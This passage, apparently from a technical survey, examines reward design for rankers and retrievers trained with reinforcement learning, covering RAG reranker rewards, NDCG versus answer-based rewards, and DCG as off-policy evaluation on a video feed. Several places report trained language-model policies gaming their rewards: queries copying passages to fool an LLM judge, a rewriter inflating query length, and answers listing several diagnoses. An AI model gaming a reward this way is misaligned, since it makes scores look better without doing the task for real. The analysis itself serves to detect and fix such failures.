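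RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline, did nearly as well without the rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the judge's occasional mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a copied query 5 and three honest queries 4. Under GRPO, the copied query gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the honest queries had scored 1. Under RLOO, its advantage is 0.5 when the honest queries score 4, and 2 when they score 1, so smaller mistakes have less effect.

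The query lengths make this explanation less certain. A query of 17 characters usually has about three words, too few to trigger the six-word rule, and the average length barely changed with the rule. If copied passages had still been common under the revised rubric, removing them should have made the queries shorter. Some of the 0.147 may come from variation between runs.

The total improvement from GRPO with the rule was 2.4 times as large by the training judge's scores as by the independent judge's. This is partly because the independent judge already rated the first policy highly, leaving less room for improvement. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the improvement was 37% by the training judge's scores and 27% by the independent judge's. Neither judge checked whether the queries found suitable jobs.

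TikTok's rewriter exploited its reward by writing longer and longer queries. This happened even though the reward comes from the relevance model that ranks videos on the live service, which makes training closer to actual use. Wen and colleagues caught the problem because they also tracked how long the rewrites were and how often the rewrites ended properly. The reward alone would have looked like steady progress. They added a mild penalty for length and for queries that reach the length limit, and they now check both the reward and these other measures before each week's new model goes live. Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed.

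## Choosing passages for a model that writes the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine fetches passages that a language model reads to answer a question. The person who asked may see only the answer. Teams can still train the system's reranker on NDCG, using human relevance grades for each passage. But the goal is a correct answer, and a relevant passage helps only if the answering model can use it.

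In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) count a passage as useful to a model if the model answers the question correctly only with the passage. They tested four open models on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant were useful in this sense. This is partly because no passage can count as useful for a question the model already answers correctly without one, and Llama 3.1-8B did so for 36% of these questions. In other cases, the passage contained the evidence but the model still answered incorrectly. Passages that didn't help tended to have wording that was harder for the model to predict.

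The choice of passages greatly affects the accuracy of the model's answers. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy was 58% with the top 20 search results, 70% with the human-marked passages and 80% with the passages that were useful to it. The 80% is an upper limit, because Zhang and colleagues chose those passages by checking the model's answers against the reference answers.

### Passages that mislead the model

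DCG gives every irrelevant passage a gain of zero. That suits a person, who loses a few seconds on a useless result, but a language model may take a wrong answer from the passage. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and telling it to abstain if the passage lacks the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway.

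Each model then received one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, whose distracting effect was either below 0.2 or above 0.8. NDCG is the same in both conditions, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 87.8% with the less distracting passages to 78.7% with the more distracting ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 90.3% to 83.5%.

Better search engines can make this worse, because they return passages closer to the subject of the question. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that for more than 60% of questions, the top ten results from dense retrievers included at least one passage with a distracting effect above 0.8.

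Even a perfect relevance ranking does not solve this problem. Trappolini and colleagues chose the best five of 25 passages for each question in two ways. Both took passages labelled relevant first, but one filled any remaining places in search order and the other filled them with the least distracting passages. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the models abstained on the rest.

| Answering model | Right, relevance only | Right, least distracting | Wrong, relevance only | Wrong, least distracting |
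|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.2 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

Choosing passages by relevance labels alone produced nearly all the right answers. Avoiding distracting passages mainly turned wrong answers into abstentions. A reward captures that benefit only if it scores an abstention above a wrong answer, but the usual measures of answer quality give both zero.

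### Passages that repeat each other

Suppose the question is which of two film directors was born first. Passage A gives the first director's birth date, passage A′ is a near-copy of A, and passage B gives the second director's birth date. All three have grade 1. Only the list A, B contains both dates needed to answer the question, but the lists A, B and A, A′ both have a DCG@2 of 1.63 and an NDCG@2 of 1.

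This problem arises because DCG adds each passage's gain regardless of what came before it. A designer could reduce a passage's gain when an earlier passage has already supplied the same fact, but someone would then have to label which facts each passage contains. Measuring each passage's usefulness separately doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses both redundancy and the case where two passages help only together. In the example, A and B might each be useless alone.

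A reward based on the final answer doesn't need such labels. Adding A′ to A doesn't change the answer, while adding B makes it correct.

### A discount for a model that reads everything

The position discount accounts for the chance that a person stops reading. A language model processes every passage in its prompt, though it may use passages in some positions better than in others. Cuconasu and colleagues varied the position of one relevant passage among four weakly distracting ones and measured how often Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

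| Position of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Moving the relevant passage from the first position to the last lowers NDCG by 61%, but answer accuracy barely changes and is highest when the passage is last, next to the question.

Order also had little effect on accuracy when the five passages came from a real search. Ranked order, reversed order and two arrangements designed around the models' preferred positions did not differ significantly from a random shuffle. Reversed order gave higher accuracy than ranked order for all four models, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that the top results include both the relevant passages and the most distracting ones, so a favourable position helps both.

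Trappolini and colleagues compared how well different metrics predict whether a set of five passages leads to a right answer. Precision, the share of passages that are relevant, predicted this better than NDCG for all 30 combinations of model and data set, with an average correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.54. Their own metric, which adds up the useful passages and subtracts a third of the distraction, with no discount for position, reached 0.64. Learning a separate weight for each position raised the average by only 0.003.

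These results concern passages already in the prompt. A reranker with a hundred candidates mostly has to decide which ones to include, and a reward that weights every place in the prompt equally would reflect that better than one with a logarithmic discount. Rank can still matter if the prompt has a length limit and the program drops the lowest-ranked passages first. Some models may also favour early passages. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports such a bias in systems that answer questions about images and text, but none of the retrieval changes tested, including reordering, improved on the default. The paper recommends fixing the answering model.

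### RRPO: a reward from the answer

In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train the reranker on the quality of the model's answer. Their method, ReRanking Preference Optimization (RRPO), needs a reference answer for each question but no relevance grades.

BM25 first fetches 100 passages of about 100 words each from Wikipedia. The reranker, a small network with about 0.3 billion parameters in most of the experiments, gives each passage a score. It then draws passages one at a time with the Plackett–Luce model described earlier. After every draw, a frozen Qwen2.5-7B answers the question from the passages picked so far. The reward for that answer is

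r = exact match + F1 + hit.

The reward is the sum of three scores. Exact match is 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 measures the word overlap between the two, from 0 to 1. Hit is 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer and −1 if it doesn't. A perfect answer earns 3 and a completely wrong one earns −1. If the reference is "Harvard University" and the model writes "at Harvard University", the answer earns 0 + 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

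RRPO's baseline is the reward that the original reranker's top passages receive at the same step. Wu and colleagues first tried the usual approach, a second network that predicts the reward, but it worked poorly with rewards that jump between a few values. Two further terms in the objective keep the policy close to the original reranker.

They trained on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions and on AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions with clearer wording. In the table, gte is the off-the-shelf reranker.

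| Passages | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, F1 | AmbigNQ, exact match | AmbigNQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 26.9 | 3.6 | 17.8 |
| BM25 order | 24.2 | 35.4 | 20.3 | 32.2 |
| gte reranker | 28.2 | 41.2 | 35.5 | 48.6 |
| gte reranker with RRPO | 30.0 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 49.7 |

RRPO raised F1 by 2.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.1 on AmbigNQ. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.1, so the gains aren't noise. Adding the ordinary reranker gave much larger gains, of 5.8 and 16.4 points. With three other rerankers, RRPO added between 0.3 and 2.3 points. It couldn't make up for a bad reranker. A Qwen3 reranker scored 25.7 on HotpotQA, below the score with no passages, and RRPO raised it only to 27.7, still far below the score with BM25's order.

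Wu and colleagues also report beating RankZephyr, a reranker with 7 billion parameters. But RRPO was trained on questions from the same two data sets, which gives it an advantage over a general-purpose reranker. Wu and colleagues don't compare it with a gte reranker trained on the same questions with relevance labels because, they say, the data sets don't label the retrieved passages. However, HotpotQA's annotators marked the supporting facts, and *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* matches those facts to 100-word Wikipedia passages. Without this comparison, it's unclear whether the gains come from the answer-based reward or from training on these questions.

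The reranker's design also limits what it can learn about redundancy. The reward depends on the whole set of passages, but the network scores each passage independently. Exact copies therefore always get the same score and end up next to each other in the ranking. Training can lower both scores or neither, but it can't make the policy skip the second copy once it has picked the first.

Results on questions that require combining facts are consistent with this limit. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the reranker had not trained on, RRPO raised F1 by 1.1 points with five passages. With three, F1 rose by 0.1 and exact match fell slightly. On the harder MuSiQue, F1 with one passage rose from 16.33 to 16.35. HotpotQA is an exception, with one of the largest gains, but the reranker had trained on similar questions. The AmbigNQ results are less informative about combinations of passages because the paper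 reports the same scores as five-passage results in one place and one-passage results in another.

### Whether the gains carry over to other models

A reranker that learns from one model's answers might work well only with that model. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained one version with Qwen2.5-3B and another with Qwen2.5-7B, then tried both with three answering models. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA.

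| Answering model | Original reranker | RRPO, trained with 3B | RRPO, trained with 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.69 | 31.56 | 31.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.23 | 42.65 | 43.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.62 | 45.99 | 46.37 |

The reranker trained with the 7B model was better for every answering model, including the 3B one. The reranker also improved the answers of models from other families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

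Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, found similar transfer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search in several rounds and select passages for a frozen Qwen2.5-14B. Compared with a single ordinary search, the trained model raised Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy on six data sets by 7.0 points. It also raised accuracy by 7.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.8 for Claude 3 Haiku, although neither was used to compute the reward during training.

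These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that each model did best with its own useful passages, next best with human-marked ones, and worst with passages chosen for a different model. Their definition of a useful passage explains part of this. If Llama can answer a question without passages, none count as useful, so a Qwen model that depends on Llama's selection receives no passages for that question. A trained reranker always supplies passages, and with only 0.3 billion parameters it probably learns general features of a helpful passage rather than the gaps in one model's knowledge. That would explain why its gains are small but carry over to other models.

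### NDCG, answer F1 and a mixture

*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (October 2026) compares the rewards most directly. Its policy is the network that turns each question into a vector for a dense retriever, which searches 21 million Wikipedia passages. During training, the program samples 32 slightly different vectors for each question, retrieves ten passages with each, and compares their rewards using a leave-one-out baseline. The stored passages and the answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, stay fixed.

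The experiment tries three rewards:

- NDCG@10, with grade 3 for passages that annotators marked as relevant, 2 for other supporting evidence and 1 for other passages that contain the answer;
- the F1 of the model's answer;
- half of each.

Training used Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and testing added five other data sets. The table also includes InfoNCE, a standard method that moves a question's vector closer to those of relevant passages and away from those of others. The last column leaves out Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

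| Training | F1, two training sets | F1, five other sets | F1, all seven | Exact match, all seven | F1, without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.17 | 39.40 | 40.76 | 32.30 | 42.88 |
| InfoNCE | 44.07 | 37.76 | 39.56 | 31.18 | 41.50 |
| NDCG | 45.08 | 39.08 | 40.80 | 32.32 | 42.97 |
| Answer F1 | 45.16 | 39.14 | 40.86 | 32.33 | 43.35 |
| Equal mixture | 45.14 | 39.48 | 41.10 | 32.96 | 43.10 |

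On the data sets used for training, all three rewards improved F1 by about a point, with final scores within 0.1 of one another. Training on NDCG therefore improved the answers about as much as rewarding the answers directly. NDCG might have done worse with grades based on topical relevance alone, because its lowest positive grade depends on whether a passage contains the reference answer.

The mixture, which the paper presents as the best overall, leads only because of Bamboogle. Answer F1 beat it on each of the other six data sets. On Bamboogle, the mixture got 27 exact matches and answer F1 got 21. Because every data set has equal weight, that six-question difference accounts for the mixture's entire lead in exact match. Each reward was also tested with only one training run. The experiment supports reinforcement learning over InfoNCE in this setting, but it does not show which of the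 three rewards is best.

The choice of reward also made little difference to how often at least one of the ten retrieved passages contained the answer. The rate was 56.3% after training with NDCG, 56.4% with the mixture and 56.7% with answer F1. Rewarding the answer therefore didn't make the retriever worse at finding evidence.

### What an answer-based reward costs

NDCG requires only a lookup of stored grades, while an answer-based reward requires running the answering model for every rollout. A training step took 5.7 minutes in *s3*, compared with 1.3 minutes in DeepRetrieval, the query rewriter from the previous section. But *s3* needed only 20 steps, so it finished training in about two hours, compared with 35 for DeepRetrieval. RRPO requires an answer after each pick, but it stores the answers and reuses them when the same passages come up again, which cuts model calls by nearly half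 late in training.

The reward also depends on how the program checks answers. Jiang and colleagues compared exact match with a looser check, which accepts an answer if it contains the reference or if a language model judges it equivalent. The looser check agreed with people on 96.4% of a sample, while exact match captured 15.8%. Average accuracy after training was 58.9% with the looser check and 50.5% with exact match. Some of that gap may arise because the looser check was also used to score the test. RRPO includes exact match in its sum, so it gives extra credit to passages that make the model's wording match the reference.

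The policies that wrote several diagnoses into one answer were using a common form of reward hacking. This is harder for a reranker, because it can influence a frozen model's answer only through the passages it chooses.

A more serious problem is that the model can answer some questions correctly without the passages. Llama 3.1-8B answered 76% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA with no passages. For such questions, a useless list of passages can earn the full reward. Comparing rollouts for the same question removes most of this false credit, because lists that all lead to the right answer tie. But the question then provides no training signal, even if some lists contain good evidence and others contain none.

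RRPO's formula doesn't remove the false credit so cleanly. Let r(t) be the reward after the policy's pick at step t and V(t) the original reranker's reward at the same step. The advantage of any pick but the last builds on

r(t) − V(t) + 0.99 · V(t + 1).

If both rerankers lead to perfect answers throughout, this is 3 − 3 + 2.97 = 2.97, whichever passages the policy picked. If both fail throughout, it is −0.99. The last term doesn't depend on the policy's picks, so its effect should average out over many rollouts, but it adds noise and can temporarily reinforce arbitrary passages on easy questions.

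Jiang and colleagues deal with easy questions by rewarding the gain in accuracy over an ordinary search. They also drop every question that the answering model gets right with an ordinary search, which cuts the training set from 169,615 questions to 70,286. The ordinary search scores zero on the remaining questions, so the reward equals plain accuracy and only the filter deals with easy questions. The drawback is that the policy never trains on questions where badly chosen passages would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

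*IG-Search* (2026) measures the passages' contribution more finely. It takes the log probability the model gives the correct answer with the retrieved passages and subtracts the average log probability with randomly chosen passages. Passages get little credit if the model already gives the correct answer a high probability without them. Raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.60 scores 2.48, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 scores only 0.05.

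A more knowledgeable answering model can also raise rewards without producing a better search policy. In *QAgent* (2025), a search policy earned higher rewards with a 7-billion-parameter answering model than with a 3-billion one because the larger model knew more, but the policy trained with the smaller model generalised slightly better. RRPO's results point the other way, so a larger answering model is not reliably a better or worse source of rewards.

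### When a mixture helps

NDCG takes little compute, and it rewards finding evidence even when the answering model doesn't use it, which matters if a system has to show its sources. It also isn't tied to one answering model, and human-marked passages were the second-best choice for every model that Zhang and colleagues tested. An answer-based reward can account for distracting and redundant passages, and it needs only a reference answer, which is often easier to get than passage grades.

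An equal mixture is not simply a compromise between the two rewards, as three lists for the same question illustrate. The answer is either fully right or fully wrong, and annotators marked one passage as relevant.

| List | Answer F1 | NDCG@10 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, marked passage missing | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer, marked passage at rank 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Wrong answer, marked passage at rank 10 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

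Because NDCG never exceeds 1, a list that leads to a wrong answer can't score higher than one that leads to a right answer, so NDCG only separates lists whose answers are equally good. The mixture should therefore help most when answers often tie, either because the question is too hard for the model with any of the sampled lists or because it can answer correctly without them. In those cases, answer F1 alone gives no update, but the mixture still rewards moving the marked passage closer to the top.

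The training algorithm affects how much these ties matter. With the leave-one-out baseline in the October study, a small difference in NDCG produces a small update. GRPO would scale that update up to full size, as it does for rerankers, so part of the training would go into the order of passages within the prompt, which hardly changes the model's answer.

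## A video feed where the metric could be compared with user behaviour

In the last section, the outcome that mattered came from a frozen model's answers. On a social media platform, the outcome is how users respond to what they see, which the platform records. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2024), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, compared DCG and NDCG with such records from ShareChat's short-video feed. They wanted to know when these metrics predict how users will respond to a new ranking policy.

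They used the metrics only to evaluate policies, not to train them. Their answer still matters for training, because if DCG equals the expected user response, a policy that raises DCG also raises that response.

### DCG as expected user response

The direct way to compare two policies is an A/B test, which gives some users the old policy and others the new one. The test takes days or weeks, and a bad new policy annoys the people who get it. Developers therefore want to predict the result from logs of the old policy, a task called off-policy evaluation.

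The logs record how users responded to each video at the rank where the old policy put it. The new policy may put the video at another rank, where more or fewer users would see it. Let v(r) be the probability that a user sees the video at rank r, and let q be the video's quality, the probability that a user who sees it responds, for example with a like. The expected response at rank r is then v(r) · q.

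Under the old policy, the logged response c is 1 with probability v(old rank) · q and 0 otherwise. Multiplying c by v(new rank) / v(old rank) gives a quantity that averages

v(old rank) · q · v(new rank) / v(old rank) = v(new rank) · q,

which is the expected response under the new policy. Adding this up over the items in a session gives

estimated response = Σ c(i) · v(new rank of i) / v(old rank of i).

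This sum is a form of DCG. The gain is c(i) / v(old rank of i), which estimates the item's quality by correcting for how few people saw it. The position discount is v(new rank of i), the probability that a user reaches that rank. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many sessions, but it can be far off in any one session.

Suppose v(r) is 1/r and a user likes a video at rank 4. Only one user in four scrolls that far, so one like there corresponds to four if every user sees the video. The estimate is therefore 4 likes if the new policy puts the video first and 0.5 if it puts the video at rank 8.

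Using judges' grades as the quality and 1/log2(r + 1) as the probability that a user sees the item at rank r gives the usual DCG formula. Jeunen and colleagues expect neither to be accurate on a real platform. The earlier *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds* (Jeunen, 2023) concluded that the logarithmic discount falls too slowly for this kind of feed. In its alternative model, each user has a scrolling budget, usually a small one, and the discount at rank r is the share of users whose budget reaches that rank. One setting gives exactly 1/r, the discount behind MRR, and a steeper one gives 2/(r(r + 1)). At rank 10, these discounts are 0.10 and 0.02, compared with 0.29 for the logarithm.

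### Five assumptions

The estimate is unbiased only if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | How it could fail on a video feed |
|---|---|
| Responses in one session don't depend on the rankings in other sessions | A user who saw a video yesterday doesn't want it again today |
| The chance of seeing an item depends only on its rank | A very good or very bad video makes the user leave the feed |
| The response to an item doesn't depend on the other items | The fifth cooking video in a row interests the user less than the first |
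| The chance of a response is the chance of seeing the item times its quality | Users trust the top of the feed and like whatever is there more readily |
| Every item that the new policy might show had some chance of being seen under the old one | The new policy brings in videos that the old one never showed |

When one item affects interest in the next, the third assumption fails. Jeunen and colleagues call this assumption reward independence across ranks, and it allows DCG to add up the items' contributions separately. The near-copies of an article that each earn full credit and the two birth dates that are useful only together are earlier examples of the same failure. An item that makes the user stop scrolling violates the second assumption instead, because it affects whether the user sees the later items.

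Wrongly assuming independence can make estimates of a new policy's value less accurate, as a simulation in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) shows. The simulated users differed in how the items in a list affected their responses, and the paper compared several ways to estimate the policy's value from logs. The error of an estimate consists of squared bias, which remains however many logs there are, and variance, which is the noise from having a limited number of them.

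| Assumption behind the estimate | Squared bias, 8 items | Variance, 8 items | Squared bias, 14 items | Variance, 14 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1.423 | 0.690 | 796.278 |
| Each response depends on one item | 7.836 | 0.001 | 18.035 | 0.006 |
| Each response depends on that item and those above it | 1.597 | 0.098 | 2.583 | 50.291 |
| A model learns which items matter | 0.006 | 0.100 | 1.024 | 5.620 |

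With eight items per list and 32,000 logged lists, assuming independence gave the largest total error. With 14 items and 8,000 lists, it gave a much smaller error than assuming nothing, because the logs covered far too few of the possible lists. Iguchi and Kishimoto's method (the last row) did best in both cases. A developer with long lists and few logs may therefore reasonably accept a false independence assumption for evaluation. Training on a biased estimate is riskier, because more data would not remove the bias and the policy would learn to produce the lists that the estimate scores too highly.

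The fourth assumption, known as the examination hypothesis, has failed a direct test on carousels, the rows of titles that streaming services use. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, summarises eye-tracking research with 87 people who chose films from carousels. The software put the rows in random order, but the chance that a person clicked on a film after looking at it still varied with the row it was in. Dividing clicks by the chance of being seen would therefore not recover a film's quality there. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026), the study behind this result, notes that nobody had previously checked the hypothesis for carousels. The hypothesis is more plausible on ShareChat's feed, where each video fills most of the phone's screen and doesn't compete with its neighbours for a click.

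For DCG, the fifth assumption requires only that users had some chance of seeing each item somewhere in the ranking, because the second and fourth assumptions let a response at one rank stand for a response at any other. The old policy therefore doesn't have to try many different orders, which matters because large platforms often use a ranker that always gives the same order for the same input. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give an example with three items that always appear in one order. Five of the six possible orders never occur, and neither do six of the nine combinations of item and position, so methods that need to observe those orders or combinations are badly biased. Tanaka and colleagues use a similar idea to DCG's to estimate purchases and viewing time after a click, using the randomness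 in what users click.

A video that the old policy never showed still has no logged responses, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however good it is. A policy trained on these logs would learn to avoid new videos. Similarly, the film recommenders got no credit for good films that a reply didn't name.

### How averaging NDCG can reverse an order

For a single context, such as one user's session, dividing by the ideal DCG can't change which policy scores higher, because both scores have the same positive divisor. But each context has its own divisor, so the division can change which policy scores higher when a developer averages over contexts.

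Jeunen and colleagues prove this with two contexts, two items and room for only one item on the screen. Item A has quality 1 in both contexts, while item B has quality 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Quality can be any amount of reward, not only a probability. One policy always shows A, and the other always shows B.

| Policy | DCG, first context | DCG, second context | Average DCG | NDCG, first context | NDCG, second context | Average NDCG |
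|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Always B | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Showing B produces more reward on average, but showing A has the higher average NDCG. The paper reports average NDCGs of 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B because it divides the second context's scores by 3.5, the sum of the two items' qualities. With room for only one item, the ideal DCG is 2.5, which gives averages of 0.70 and 0.50. A has the higher average NDCG either way, so the proof holds.

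Compared with always showing A, always showing B loses 1 in the first context and gains 1.5 in the second. Normalisation leaves the loss at 1 but reduces the gain to 0.6. Average NDCG is a weighted average of DCG in which each context has a weight of 1 divided by its ideal DCG.

Jeunen and colleagues trained 192 recommendation models on half of the interactions in MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, and tested them on the other half with the logarithmic discount and a cutoff of 100. For about a quarter of all pairs of models, DCG and NDCG put the two models in opposite orders. All 192 were versions of two basic designs with different settings, so the comparison resembles the choice a developer makes when tuning a system.

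The reversal can't happen if every context has the same ideal DCG. Jeunen and colleagues note that it disappears when each user has the same number of held-out items. It also can't happen for the lists of diagnoses with a single reference answer, because their ideal DCG is always 1. The ideal DCG does vary across the film requests, since one reply may name a single film and another 13.

### What the weights do in training

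GRPO cancels the ideal DCG, but Dr. GRPO and RLOO keep the scale of the reward, so the ideal DCG affects what the policy learns under those two methods.

Suppose the two contexts in the example look the same to the policy, which shows B with probability p. The two averages are

average DCG = 1 + 0.25p

average NDCG = 0.70 − 0.20p

With the same users and items, training on DCG pushes p toward 1, and training on NDCG pushes it toward 0. A policy trained on NDCG would end up always showing A and earn 20% less reward than one that always shows B. With GRPO, the two contexts have equal weight and opposite effects, so their updates cancel on average and p does not consistently rise or fall.

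If the policy can tell the contexts apart, it can show A in the first and B in the second, which is best under both metrics. Normalisation matters only when the policy can't do well in every context at once, because the model is too small, the training is too short or the input has too little information. This is usually the case, since all contexts share the same parameters and an update for one affects the others.

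NDCG gives less weight to contexts where more DCG can be gained. In the film data, the ideal DCG is 1 for a reply that names one film and 5.36 for a reply that names 13. Putting a relevant film first instead of an irrelevant one, with the rest of the list unchanged, adds 1 to NDCG for the one-film reply and 0.19 for the 13-film reply. On a video feed, a user who likes many videos has a high ideal DCG, so an extra like from that user counts for less than one from someone who rarely likes anything. This weighting is wrong if the company wants as many likes as possible.

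### A week of user data

Jeunen and colleagues checked how well the metrics track real behaviour using a week of data from an A/B test with over 40 million users. The test changed the ranker but left the program that picks the candidate videos unchanged. They compared each metric's daily value with that day's average number of positive responses per session.

Users of the platform scroll through a first-level feed, and tapping a video opens a second-level feed with more videos like it. Explicit feedback means actions such as likes, and implicit feedback means signals such as watching a video to the end. The table gives the correlation between the daily metric and the daily response. "Plain DCG" uses the logarithmic discount and the raw responses. "Corrected DCG" uses a discount learned from the platform's data and adjusts each response for the chance that the user saw the video. NDCG here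 is the normalised form of the corrected DCG.

| Feed and feedback | Policy | Plain DCG | Corrected DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level, explicit | Old | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.91 |
| First level, explicit | New | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| First level, implicit | Old | 0.57 | 0.70 | −0.80 |
| First level, implicit | New | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.32 |
| Second level, explicit | Old | 0.75 | 0.79 | −0.42 |
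| Second level, explicit | New | 0.28 | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| Second level, implicit | Old | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.93 |
| Second level, implicit | New | 0.55 | 0.88 | −0.77 |

The old policy, also called the logging policy, produced the logs. In the first row, corrected DCG's correlation with the online result is 0.98 and NDCG's is −0.91. In all eight rows, corrected DCG has a higher correlation than plain DCG, and NDCG's correlation is negative.

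The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. When the formula evaluates the old policy on that policy's own logs, each item's new rank equals its old rank, so the ratio v(new rank) / v(old rank) is 1 and the corrected DCG is the number of responses in the logs. That number should match the online result almost by definition. The match isn't perfect, probably because the platform applies business rules after the ranker, so users don't see exactly the order the ranker chose. On the second-level feed, the team also capped the correction at 200, because a few responses from far down the list would otherwise have dominated the total.

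The rows for the new policy are a harder test because the formula must predict responses to a ranking that the logged users did not see. The correlations are 0.91, 0.17, 0.49 and 0.88. Jeunen and colleagues suggest that the poor results for implicit feedback on the first-level feed come from violations of the second and third assumptions. A user who taps a video leaves that feed, so whether someone watches one video to the end depends heavily on the other videos.

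All these correlations also rest on very few points. The published p-values are consistent with six daily values for the first-level feed and five for the second. Having 40 million users makes each daily value precise but doesn't add any days. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.98 from six points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.82 to almost 1, and a correlation of 0.49 from five points is compatible with anything from −0.69 to 0.96. Even these ranges are too narrow if neighbouring days resemble each other. Only three of the eight correlations for corrected DCG and two of the eight for NDCG are statistically significant.

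### Why NDCG fell when responses rose

Jeunen and colleagues explain the negative correlations with two sessions. In one, the user sees two videos and responds to one. In the other, the user sees 1,000 and responds to ten. The second session contains more responses, so it usually has a higher DCG. But its NDCG tends to be lower, because an ideal ranking would have put all ten at the top and a real ranker will scatter them.

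Suppose the discount is logarithmic, the short session's one successful video is at rank 2, and the long session's ten successful videos are at every 100th rank from 100 to 1,000.

| Session | Responses | DCG | Ideal DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Long | 10 | 1.15 | 4.54 | 0.25 |

On a day with more long sessions, the average response and DCG rise while the average NDCG falls. The negative correlation may therefore reflect how long people stayed on the app that day and be weak evidence about the quality of the ranking.

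For the same reason, the daily correlations are not a good guide to training rewards. Reinforcement learning compares different rankings for the same context, where DCG and NDCG always agree on which is better. A day with unusually keen users changes the metrics even if the policy stays the same. Jeunen and colleagues say that the negative correlations don't make NDCG useless for evaluation. They ran a second test of whether a metric can identify the better of two policies, which matters more to developers.

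### A test on differences between policies

This test covered five days of an experiment on the second-level feed and four kinds of response. The new policy clearly improved online results in all 20 combinations of day and response, and every offline metric, including NDCG, also showed an improvement each time. NDCG therefore ranked the two policies correctly, even though it had moved against user response from day to day.

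Jeunen and colleagues counted how often each metric also found the improvement statistically significant. DCG did so more often than NDCG over a wide range of caps on the correction, so it was more sensitive. Without any cap, DCG became so noisy that it lost sensitivity. NDCG was unaffected because a response from far down the list inflates both DCG and the ideal DCG, so their ratio stays between 0 and 1.

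The agreement on direction in 20 out of 20 cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the cases come from an experiment in which the new policy was better. A metric that always scored the new policy higher would also have been right 100% of the time. DCG and NDCG agreed on every pair in the test, so it can't show which is more reliable when they disagree. On MovieLens, they disagreed about one pair in four.

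### For and against averaging NDCG

*A Hybrid LTR-based System via Social Context Embedding for Recommending Solutions* (2026), a paper on finding fixes for software bugs, gives the usual argument for normalisation, which is that queries with few results would otherwise always score lower than queries with many. If a search engine's developers care equally about every query, a question with one right answer should count as much as one with ten. Questions with many right answers would dominate an average of unnormalised DCG.

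The same argument can apply to a video feed. A company may worry that a small group of very active users accounts for most of the likes, and that a policy trained on total likes would serve them at everyone else's expense. NDCG limits any one session's influence. Jeunen and colleagues accept that this helps with outliers, but they would rather choose an online measure that treats users as the company wants, and then derive an estimate of it. Dividing by the ideal DCG gives active users less weight, but nobody chose how much less, because the amount depends on the discount and on how many responses those users happened to leave.

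Normalisation also requires the ideal ranking's DCG, which depends on the true quality of every item. Logged responses give only a noisy estimate of that quality. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026), a study of models that decide who should receive a scarce resource, explains that sorting by noisy estimates puts lucky items on top, so the estimated ideal is too high and NDCG too low. Suppose a user would like each of two videos with probability 0.5, and there is room for one. The true ideal is 0.5, but at least one of the two logged responses is a like 75% of the time, so the estimated ideal averages 0.75.

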